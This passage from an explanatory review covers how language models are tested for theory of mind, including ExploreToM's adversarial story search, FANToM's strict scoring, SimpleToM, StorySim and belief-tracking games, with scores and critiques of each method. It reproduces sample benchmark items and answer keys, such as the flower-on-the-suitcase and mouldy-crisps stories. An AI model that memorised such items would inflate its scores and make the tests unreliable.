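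De Haan and colleagues instead think the models struggle with 2A and 2B because they have trouble picturing the room. A person imagines Adu walking in and immediately "sees" the flower on the suitcase, while a model has to work out from words that an object on top of something is visible. The scores give this some support, because the same models did well on alterations about a trusted friend or a phone call. They also handled a see-through shoe box, but that story states outright that "you can see what is inside".

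In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this kind of explanation. They added one missing inference at a time to 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers, to find out which addition would lead the model to answer correctly. GPT-4 answered each version of each story 20 times.

| What the story states | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
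| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann cite this study when they trace many of the errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, but its detailed results are less favourable to that view. Telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Accuracy reached 90% only when the story said that the character recognised the contents, which comes close to giving away the answer. GPT-4 therefore struggled mainly to infer what a person knows from what she looks at, which Pi and colleagues regard as a crucial part of theory of mind.

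The experiment also counts against the idea that GPT-4 only matches patterns. The version GPT-4 answered with 90% accuracy is no closer to the standard story than the version it answered with 20% accuracy, so resemblance to familiar items can't explain the improvement.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components in two open models that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to a person's outdated belief, but also to an outdated photograph, which involves no mind. Such a mechanism is more general than a memorised plot, but it isn't specific to people. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the models also do something special for beliefs.

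### Are the disputed answers wrong?

In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room before the question is asked. De Haan and colleagues left that detail out of 2B. Adu "enters the room" in one sentence and is described in the next as not knowing what happened while he was away. The test question is where he will look for the flower.

If the question is about the moment he opens the door, "on the chest" is a sensible answer, because he has no reason yet to expect the flower anywhere else. The answer scored as correct, "on the suitcase", assumes that he has already glanced around and that nothing blocks his view. The phrase "look for" also suggests that he hasn't yet seen the flower. 2A has the same gap.

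Other items in the set have problems too. In one, a driver who can't read reaches a sign that points left to his destination, and the model has to predict which way he will turn. The only answer the story supports is that nobody can tell. GPT-5 got zero for this question. Another item states that a man is delighted to find a box and then asks whether this is true or false. DeepSeek R1 understandably went back and forth over whether the delight was part of the story or part of the question.

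Comparing models with people would help settle such cases. Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people, who failed half of them. People may also fall back on the familiar plot, or the expected answers may be less obvious than the test-writers thought. Either way, a model's failure on these items isn't good evidence that it lacks something all people have.

Still, the ambiguity doesn't fully justify the models' answers. Claude's summary of its reasoning about 2B doesn't address whether Adu would notice a flower on top of a suitcase, though such summaries don't always show how a model reached its answer. A fairer item would restore the missing sentence and ask what Adu believes after looking around. A model that still answered "on the chest" would clearly be wrong.

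### Why one wrong answer can fail a whole set

Instead of altering a story, a tester can ask about the same story in several ways. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, wrote about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one conversation, Kailey steps out for coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. The questions then cover this one fact from several angles:

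- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who could correctly answer a question about the dog's breed? The model gives a list of names, then says yes or no for each person.
- Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? Again the model gives a list, then says yes or no for each person.

All of these questions depend on working out who was in the room. Kim and colleagues therefore give credit for a type of question, such as who could answer, only if the model gets every question of that type right for a given piece of information. Their strictest score requires correct answers across all six types. They call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model gets some questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning.

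An average score doesn't show whether an assistant's mistakes are concentrated in one conversation or spread across several. Suppose two assistants each answer six questions about each of ten conversations, and each makes six mistakes, for an average of 90%. The first made all its mistakes about one conversation and answered every question about the other nine correctly. The second made one mistake in each of six conversations, so it got only four fully right. The second assistant is more dangerous in an office, because people ask about the same thing in different ways. It might correctly tell Tom that Ruth hasn't heard about the new meeting time, then an hour later leave her off a list of people who still need to be told.

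The scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce show how much the scoring rule can matter. Llama 3.3 got 96.4% on BigToM, a test that averages separate answers, and 0% on FANToM's all-questions score. GPT-4o got 98% and 11.1%, and the reasoning model o1-preview got 98.3% and 44.4%. The scoring rule accounts for only part of the gap, because FANToM's long conversations are also harder than BigToM's short stories. Strict scoring also means that one faulty question can fail a whole set. Kim and colleagues had people check the multiple-choice answers and removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the checkers marked as wrong.

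### What a high score now justifies

A model that scores high on public question tests can usually say what a character believes in a short story with a familiar plot. Few models could do that in 2022, but it is no longer reasonable to say that language models fail the Sally-Anne task. Nearly all recent models pass, so the score is little help in choosing between them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) warns that structured tasks like these may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is.

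The score also applies only to a particular model with particular settings. Claude aced Ullman's alterations about labels and phone calls with reasoning on, but it lost three points out of ten on them with reasoning off, which is how someone might run it to save money. The newest model in the January 2026 study was GPT-5, from 2025, so the study's results can't be carried over to models released in late 2026. Those models may well handle the flower on the suitcase, but their training data may have included descriptions of it.

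Before relying much on a high score, Tom should find out whether the test included characters with true beliefs, and whether the model had to answer several forms of question about the same fact correctly. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for further controls to rule out learned associations as an explanation. New plots, whether written by people or found by a program such as ExploreToM, would help more than new names. For example, Ruth could miss the update but walk past a lobby screen that shows the day's meetings. An assistant that says she still believes the meeting is at three has probably recognised the old story and missed the screen.

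## Tests built by searching for a model's mistakes

People who write test stories by hand soon run out of new plots, and a published plot loses its value as a test once models have trained on it. In adversarial generation, a program writes many stories, tries them on a model and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of this kind called ExploreToM, which has produced some of the lowest scores in the field. These scores are easy to misread.

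### How ExploreToM writes a story

ExploreToM first prompts a language model to generate a plausible setting with a few characters, two rooms, an object, containers that could hold it, and topics of conversation. It then builds the plot from a small, fixed set of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move the object to another container or room, change its condition (by salting an apple, for example), tell someone about a change, or chat about a topic. They can talk privately or in front of everyone in the room. Each action has preconditions. For example, characters can't enter a room they are already in.

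Sclar and colleagues programmed how each action changes three records: the facts, what each character believes about the facts, and what each character thinks every other character believes. If Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone still there knows that she has left and knows that the others there know it. People elsewhere, who didn't see her leave, still believe she is in the kitchen.

Two modifiers make the stories harder. A character can watch an action in secret, or be in the room but too distracted to notice it. In earlier computer-generated tests, everyone who saw an event also knew who else had seen it.

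The following story uses ExploreToM's rules but is set in Tom's office. Tom and Ruth are in the meeting room with a signed contract.

| Action | Contract is in | Tom thinks | Ruth thinks | Tom thinks Ruth thinks | Ruth thinks Tom thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tom puts the contract in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 2. Tom moves it to the cabinet while Ruth is distracted by her phone | Cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer | Cabinet | Drawer |
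| 3. Ruth leaves the room | Cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer | Cabinet | Drawer |
| 4. Tom moves the contract to the safe | Safe | Safe | Drawer | Cabinet | Drawer |

Ruth misses the second action, but Tom assumes that she saw it. Both of them know that she is out of the room for the fourth, so Tom still thinks she believes the contract is in the cabinet. ExploreToM could now ask:

- **First order:** In which container will Ruth search for the contract? (The drawer.)
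- **Second order:** In which container does Tom think that Ruth will search for the contract? (The cabinet.)

A model that just reports where the contract is will answer "the safe" to both questions and get both wrong. A model that overlooks the phone will answer "the cabinet" to both and get only the second right.

ExploreToM takes the correct answers from its records, so no language model decides them. In a check by Sclar and colleagues, hand-written answers to 100 questions about 12 stories matched ExploreToM's 99% of the time. ExploreToM can also use a language model to rewrite the bare list of actions as prose, but agreement then fell to 89%, so Sclar and colleagues use the bare stories for testing and keep the prose versions for training.

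### Searching for stories that a model fails

Most random stories are poor tests of theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues randomly generated stories in which people only enter, leave and move objects. Only 13% to 32% of these stories, depending on the number of people and moves, had any question whose answer depends on which character it is about.

ExploreToM therefore builds its stories step by step, adding three actions at a time. It questions the target model about each partial story and extends the one with the lowest value of

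f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here s is the partial story and g(s) is the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), estimates how far the story is from meeting the tester's conditions, such as having exactly three characters. ExploreToM tries 50 random continuations and calculates

h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that meet the conditions)

Suppose the model answers 4 of 10 questions about one partial story correctly, and 30 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions. Then g is 0.4, h is 0.04, and f is 0.44. For another partial story, the model answers 5 of 10 correctly and all 50 continuations meet the conditions, so f is 0.5. ExploreToM extends the first story because its f is lower. Since h can't exceed 0.1 with these settings, the model's mistakes largely determine the choice.

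The formula comes from A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route, in which g is the distance already covered. That distance never shrinks as the route gets longer, which helps A* guarantee the shortest route. But a model's accuracy can rise or fall as a story grows, and ExploreToM tries only some of the possible extensions, so it may miss the hardest story.

A simpler method produces stories nearly as hard as those from A* search. Sclar and colleagues also generated complete stories without the step-by-step search and kept the ones that were hardest for Llama-3.1-70B. With the same budget, A* produced stories that were only two percentage points harder, though they were also 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping the stories that the model fails, whichever method generates them.

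### What the search found in 2024

Sclar and colleagues searched separately for mistakes by Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Mixtral, using 18 sets of permitted actions. The table gives accuracy on first-order questions for six of these sets, all of which also allow entering and leaving.

| Permitted actions | Secret or distracted witnesses? | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object between containers | No | 18% | 40% |
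| Moving an object between containers | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| Moving an object between containers and rooms | No | 11% | 9% |
| Moving an object between containers and rooms | Yes | 10% | 16% |
| Chatting privately about a topic | No | 75% | 77% |
| Chatting privately about a topic | Yes | 66% | 59% |

The often-quoted scores of 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o are each model's lowest on any of the 18 sets. Their averages across all the sets are about 30% and 38%. The questions about conversations have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get half of them right by guessing, which may explain part of the difference in scores between sets.

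One of GPT-4o's mistakes went like this:

1. David and Sarah enter a study room.
2. Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet.
3. David leaves.
4. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a chest.

GPT-4o said that Sarah would look in the filing cabinet, although she never left the room.

The models did even worse when every character would give the same answer. In the contract story, for example, Tom and Ruth would both look for the contract in the meeting room. GPT-4o got 37% of such questions right, compared with 58% of questions whose answer depends on the character. Llama's scores were 31% and 49%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably keep track of plain facts, which they need to do before they can keep track of beliefs.

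Another possible explanation is that the models are biased toward answers in which someone in the story is mistaken, as some of the reasoning models whose scores de Haan and colleagues reproduce seemed to be. GPT-4o's answer about Sarah fits this explanation. Asking where the prototype is now would help separate the two explanations, because a model that answers this question correctly but is wrong about Sarah has kept track of the facts.

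These results are two years old, and published ExploreToM scores for newer models are scarce. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 1,066 questions from the released ExploreToM data. GPT-4o got 67% right and DeepSeek-v3 65%. A Qwen model with only half a billion parameters got 61% without special training, so the questions barely separated it from much larger models.

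*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on nine other question sets. On ToMi, a 2019 set of computer-generated stories similar to the Sally-Anne test, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 71% and GPT-3.5 scored 72%. The models had to choose from a list of options, so these scores may not apply to an agent that reasons at length. They also don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on ExploreToM, because measuring that would require running the search again.

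### What an adversarial score means

The stories are in the test because GPT-4o did badly on them, so a score of 9% doesn't mean that it would be wrong about people 91% of the time in an office.

A program that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin has a true accuracy of 50%. If a tester generates 50 stories with five questions each and keeps the ten on which the program does worst, the program's score on those ten will be about 18% on average. If the tester generates 500 stories and keeps the worst ten, the score will probably be 0%. The score falls because the tester has more stories to choose from, not because the program has changed.

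If the tester put the same questions to the coin-flipper again, its score would return to about 50%. A language model's mistakes tend to be more stable. When Chung and colleagues repeated 1,554 questions that Jev, a model built to choose between given options, had got wrong, it got only 10% right. Failures found by a search can therefore be real and repeatable even if they are uncommon.

These tests can also show where a model is weak. If it keeps failing on stories in which someone is distracted, its developers know what to work on, and Tom knows not to let it assume that everyone in a meeting heard what was said.

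Comparing models is harder, because each search produces a different test. Sclar and colleagues tested each model on the stories they had found by searching for the other models' mistakes. The scores below include answers to second-order questions, which the search had not used to choose the stories.

| Stories found by searching against | Llama-3.1-70B's score | GPT-4o's score | Mixtral's score |
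|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Every model did worst on the stories chosen for its own failures, but those stories were also hard for the other models. GPT-4o led Llama by 11 points on the stories chosen for Llama's failures, but by only one point on those chosen for GPT-4o's. A comparison of two models should use the same stories for both, preferably ones selected without using either model.

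Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same problem in other language tests. They used 18 older models, one at a time, to filter out easy questions. Model rankings changed with the filtering model, and models built on the same base as that model dropped the most. The questions that remained also included an unusually large share on which human annotators disagreed.

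Disputed questions become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of a program's questions, and a model is marked wrong on all of them. If the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, about one in six of its apparent failures is due to an error in the key. At 99%, about two in three are. The 99% agreement that Sclar and colleagues measured is reassuring for the models of 2024, but a tester who searches for mistakes in a much stronger model needs to check the failures by hand.

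Testing a fix on questions chosen because models failed them also exaggerates how much it helps, because a model can hardly get worse on questions it has already failed. Chung and colleagues gave models a supporting reason alongside each possible answer. This raised Jev's accuracy by 51.4 points on a set containing many questions that models had previously failed, but by only 3.7 points on newly prepared material. A developer who fixes an assistant should therefore measure the improvement on new stories.

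### StorySim: new stories without a search

A tester can create difficult stories without looking at any model's answers. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, do this with a program called StorySim. The tester writes a storyboard, which specifies the characters, a map of the rooms, the length of the story and a few events that must happen at particular times. StorySim fills in the rest at random. For example, a storyboard might require these events in a story of 100:

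1. Bob and Charlie meet Alice and see which room she goes to next.
2. Charlie meets Alice again in a different room, without Bob.
3. Alice moves to a third room alone.

Getachew and Saparov ask a model where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. They also ask where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, a factual question with the same answer. A model that gets only the factual question right can find the event but doesn't connect it to Bob's belief. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the factual question specifies which event to look for, but working out which event shaped Bob's belief is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

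Every model tested, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models, did better on the factual question than on the belief question. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4 by only nine points on the belief question. Twelve students who answered questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%, so people can follow the stories.

Getachew and Saparov had suspected that models would simply name the last place Alice went. But when models named a wrong room, it was most often the first one where the characters had met. In other failures, the models gave no answer. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked information, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes ran out of space while retracing the story. An office assistant that did either would leave Ruth without an answer.

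These stories were chosen without regard to whether models failed them, so a model's score on them estimates its accuracy on stories from the same storyboard. The score doesn't estimate its accuracy in office work, where people send emails instead of moving between rooms. Someone in every story has an outdated belief, so a tester would also need stories in which everyone is up to date.

### Training on generated stories

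A program that writes test stories can also write training material. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions and answers from ExploreToM, and its ToMi score rose from 68% to 95%. But ToMi's stories consist of people entering and leaving rooms and moving objects, and ExploreToM's stories can include all three actions, so the model had practised on very similar stories. Its score on the conversations in FANToM went from 0.3% to 0.2%, which Sclar and colleagues suggest is because those conversations are much longer than the training stories.

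In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on several of these question sets. The table compares the version trained only on ExploreToM with the original model prompted to reason step by step.

| Test | Before training | After training on ExploreToM |
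|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| FANToM | 27.0% | 14.5% |

Another version was trained on first-, second- and third-order questions in Hi-ToM. It then scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones, which were not in its training. Deeper nesting should make a question harder, so Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model had learned a pattern in the templates used to generate the stories.

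Lu and colleagues report a similar mismatch between accuracy and reasoning. After reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM stories, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 61% to 93% on ExploreToM, while its written reasoning shrank to little more than the answer. The seven-billion-parameter version learned to produce more useful reasoning. When Lu and colleagues gave that reasoning to GPT-4o-mini with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77%. A higher score therefore doesn't show that training has improved a model's reasoning, although training can do so.

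"Yes" is the correct answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" to only 4%, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right. The search for stories that the target models got wrong may have caused this imbalance. If those models tended to answer "no", they would have failed mostly on stories whose correct answer was "yes".

*OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that focuses on "observer-self conflict", in which one person thinks another holds a belief that contradicts their own. Tom is in this position at the end of the contract story, since he knows the contract is in the safe but thinks Ruth believes it is in the cabinet. The system adds actions such as lying about a location, watching through a one-way mirror and tricking someone into passing on a lie. It tracks beliefs up to the fourth order, while ExploreToM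 stops at the second.

OSCToM's story generator learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out sequences of actions and receives a reward for each story:

R = 0.40 × conflict + 0.30 × depth + 0.15 × deception + 0.075 × social complexity + 0.075 × changes over time

Small language models trained on a larger model's ratings of 10,000 stories estimate these quantities. The reward doesn't depend on whether any model would answer questions about the story incorrectly. OSCToM therefore searches for stories that look difficult, which isn't adversarial generation in the sense used here. Srishty and colleagues acknowledge that the generator might learn to produce complicated stories that don't require much reasoning.

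The OSCToM team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results and report that it scored 76% on FANToM, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM. This comparison is misleading because the two teams must have scored the test differently. For Llama-3.1-8B without the training, the OSCToM team report 66%, while Sclar and colleagues report 0.3%. A better estimate of the gain from OSCToM's training is ten points. On Hi-ToM, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one (65.3% against 67.8%). On ToMi, it scored 79.5%, well below the 95% that Sclar and colleagues achieved.

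Srishty and colleagues also say that their model answers faster than ExploreToM because it doesn't have to search. But ExploreToM searches only when it writes stories, and the model trained on those stories also answers without searching. Srishty and colleagues haven't yet built a separate test from their own stories, so we can't learn from OSCToM how often current models fail when beliefs conflict in this way.

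### What a tester should report

Suppose a tester searches for mistakes in Tom's assistant. A useful report would include several results besides the score on the hardest stories. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the report | Result | What Tom can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the assistant, with the settings Tom uses: 2,000 stories tried, the worst 50 kept | 20% correct on those 50 | Serious failures exist, and the 50 stories show what they look like |
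| 500 random stories in which the characters' beliefs differ, and 500 in which everyone is up to date | 91% and 96% correct | The assistant is usually right about stories of this kind, and it seldom treats informed people as mistaken |
| Factual questions about the same 1,000 stories | 99% correct | Most of the mistakes are about beliefs, not facts |
| Stories of a type that the developers didn't use for training, such as who has read which draft of a contract | 78% correct | Some of the skill is specific to familiar stories, so new situations in the office will probably go worse than 91% |

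The random stories come in two groups because an ordinary random sample would contain few stories in which beliefs differ. The tester should name the exact model, since a search against one version may miss the next version's weaknesses. The tester should also check the answers to the 50 worst stories by hand.

The random sample is the better guide to how the assistant will perform on ordinary days, when nobody is trying to fool it. If a rival wants to keep Ruth out of the meeting, the result of the search for mistakes matters more. The rival needs only one message that works, and with access to the same model can try hundreds before sending one.

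## Small games in which the model must act on what others know

To find out whether an assistant will write to Ruth, a tester has to give it a task other than answering questions. Small games are an easy way to do this. The model chooses a move, the rules set what each move is worth, and the score doesn't depend on how well the model can explain itself.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

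Riemer and colleagues use repeated games to measure literal and functional theory of mind separately in the same model. For a game of T rounds, they define two quantities:

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

functional regret = (r₁* − r₁) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

In the first formula, a₁ is the partner's actual move in round one and â₁ is the model's prediction of it. The function φ converts moves into whatever the tester cares about, such as intentions or beliefs, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. In the second formula, r₁ is what the model earned in round one, and r₁* is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned. Regret doesn't depend on any prediction, so a model can do well on it without giving one.

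The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors against a partner who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player who always plays paper earns one point a round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often and averages zero, so its regret is one point a round. Random play is a sensible defence against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but after forty rocks in a row it ignores strong evidence about what the partner will play next.

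| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller 32B version) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted nearly every move but played about as well as a random player. Its predictions were good enough to win almost every round, so it failed at using them to choose its own moves. Llama-3 70B, a later model, still had some trouble with this even when the prompt stated the partner's next move. It lost 0.238 points a round, more than the table-based learner lost without that help.

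The reasoning model in the last row had the opposite problem. It played slightly better than the learner, although it predicted only 64% of the moves when asked. Its skill didn't carry over to a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on what the other player does. There its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the learner. Newer models can do better against opponents who adapt. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 adjusted to rock-paper-scissors opponents of differing sophistication and outperformed people.

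The learner succeeds with only a table of which moves worked and no concept of a belief, so a good score is weak evidence of theory of mind. The game fails Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing criterion for a theory of mind test, because learned association is enough to win it. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they care about whether an agent adapts, not how. A bad score is more informative, because an agent that can't exploit a partner who always plays rock is unlikely to adapt to Ruth's habits.

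They also propose a way to check whether a game rewards adaptation. The tester takes the best strategy against one partner, plays it against another partner drawn at random, and measures the loss. In rock-paper-scissors with three fixed partners, the average loss is one point a round. In an office where everyone wants to hear about every change, the loss would be zero, so a test set there could not measure adaptation.

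### Mary and the mouldy crisps

An agent can also go wrong before it has to choose a move of its own. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a test around stories of two sentences, such as this one: a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks. The model has to know that nobody can see through a Pringles can. It then answers three questions:

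1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. The team tested 21 models on questions with two possible answers each, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
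|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Gu and colleagues call the first question explicit theory of mind and the other two applied. Here all three count as literal, because the model only predicts or judges what someone else does. The gap is therefore within literal theory of mind. A model can answer correctly that Ruth hasn't seen the new time and still predict that she will turn up at ten.

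One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control. The answer relied on information that was in the prompt but that the neighbour didn't have. Including the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly improved either model's accuracy.

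The low scores on the third question are harder to interpret. Somebody in every story is unaware of the problem, so the right answers are always that she isn't aware and that what she did was reasonable. A model that always answered "no" would get 100% on the first question and 0% on the third, which is not far from GPT-4o's pattern. A bias towards "no" can't be the whole explanation, because the question about behaviour offers two actions instead of yes and no, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgment score rose from 25% to 84% with the reminder. But the test still needs stories in which Mary has looked inside the can, just as false-belief tests need characters whose beliefs are true.

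Later results give more reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories and measured 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for a model of the same name, so the result depends heavily on how the tester asks. On OpenToM, a test with longer stories, Saxena and colleagues found a difference of at most 8.5 points between the two kinds of question for the three small models they tried. According to *DialToM* (2026), however, another test, RecToM, did find a gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour.

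When Chung and colleagues gave 12 models 891 SimpleToM questions in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.0%. Valen scored highest, at 75.1%, but ranked ninth across all nine of their tests. A high score on SimpleToM alone is therefore weak evidence of general social reasoning. Saxena and colleagues recommend that testers report the score for recognising mental states separately from the score for applying them, which would at least stop a near-perfect score on the first question from hiding the scores on the other two.

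### Ask, tell or pass

In the moved-meeting case, Tom's assistant could tell Ruth the new time, ask her something, or stay silent. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game with the same three options. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. People walk in and out of a room and put objects into containers. Anyone in the room sees what happens there, while anyone outside learns only who enters or leaves. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of which container. It can then ask or tell a player something, or pass.

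A correct answer earns the answerer's team one point, and asking or telling loses the team half a point. Telling B what is in the bag raises the score from zero to half a point if B is wrong about it, but lowers the score from one point to half a point if B is right. Always telling B therefore gains as much in one case as it loses in the other, so the model has to work out whether B is right.

| What the model sees | Who must name the contents | Best move |
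|---|---|---|
| C puts a ball in the bag, and the model stays in the room | The model | Pass, because it knows |
| The model puts a stapler in the bag and leaves while B and others stay | The model | Ask B, because someone may have moved it |
| C puts a ball in the box, B leaves, and C replaces the ball with a banana | B | Tell B |
| C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and nobody touches the bag | B | Pass, because B is right anyway |
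| D puts a ball in the bag, C leaves, and D replaces the ball with an orange | C, an opponent | Pass, because C will get it wrong (a lie also counts as correct) |

Ackerman wrote 26 such scenarios and gave each to 28 models ten times, varying the objects and containers. Ten people played each scenario once and did well on every kind of scenario. The scenarios are balanced so that a player who always makes the same plausible move in a given task scores 50%. Ackerman also searched 4.6 trillion words and word fragments of public training data for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Most were rare or absent, so the models had probably not trained on the game.

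Some models had to give their move at once, and others could write out their reasoning first. Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task, while the newest ones matched people at judging what others know. His more detailed results don't fully fit this summary, since GPT-4o, first released in 2024, chose correctly 90% of the time when it had to decide whether a teammate knew the contents. The table below gives results for two newer models and the average for seven of the more capable ones, all without written reasoning.

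| What the model has to distinguish | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of seven | Average when given a list of who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 50% | 50% | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows or is mistaken | 98% | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its absent teammate is right or mistaken | 98% | 60% | 64% | 97% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 78% | 54% | 61% | 77% |

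Most of the mistakes in the third row were needless messages, like those from the assistant that keeps telling Ruth things she already knows. In one scenario, B sees an orange go into the bag and leaves, and the orange stays there. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. When it wrote out its reasoning, it noted that B had seen the orange, and it passed.

For the control experiment in the last column, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rest of the game unchanged. The capable models then usually chose well, so they had understood the rules and the points but had struggled to work out who knew what while choosing a move. The list did not consistently help six of the seven weakest models, which seem to have trouble with the strategy as well.

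In another control, six of the capable models answered questions about the stories instead of making moves. When asked what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. Ackerman asked that question only about mistaken teammates, but the models' typical error was to inform teammates who were right. The gap between this result and the 64% in the table therefore doesn't prove that the models know what B believes and don't use it. A fair comparison would also ask what B believes in the story about the orange.

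### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored exactly 50%, the score a player gets by passing every time. Scores on this task didn't rise with a model's general ability or release date, though scores on the other tasks did.

The scoring leaves some doubt about what a pass shows, because a model that passes may be gambling sensibly. Suppose the model saw an apple go into the box and then left the room. Asking B guarantees half a point after the fee, while passing earns a full point if the apple is still there. Passing is therefore the better bet if the apple is more than 50% likely to have stayed there, and the rules don't specify how often players move things.

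Ackerman's question control makes this less likely. When he asked the models whether they knew *for certain* what the container held, with no points at stake, they were right only 61.5% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5%. They answered the same question about their teammate correctly 95% of the time. The models could account for the possibility that B's knowledge was out of date, but often failed to do the same for their own.

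This matters in Tom's office because an assistant's information can go out of date between checks. If it read the calendar at noon and Tom moved the meeting again at one, it will confidently tell Ruth the wrong time unless it considers that something may have changed. A rule to reread the calendar before sending any message would help here, but such rules don't cover a change that Tom and Ruth agree on over the phone.

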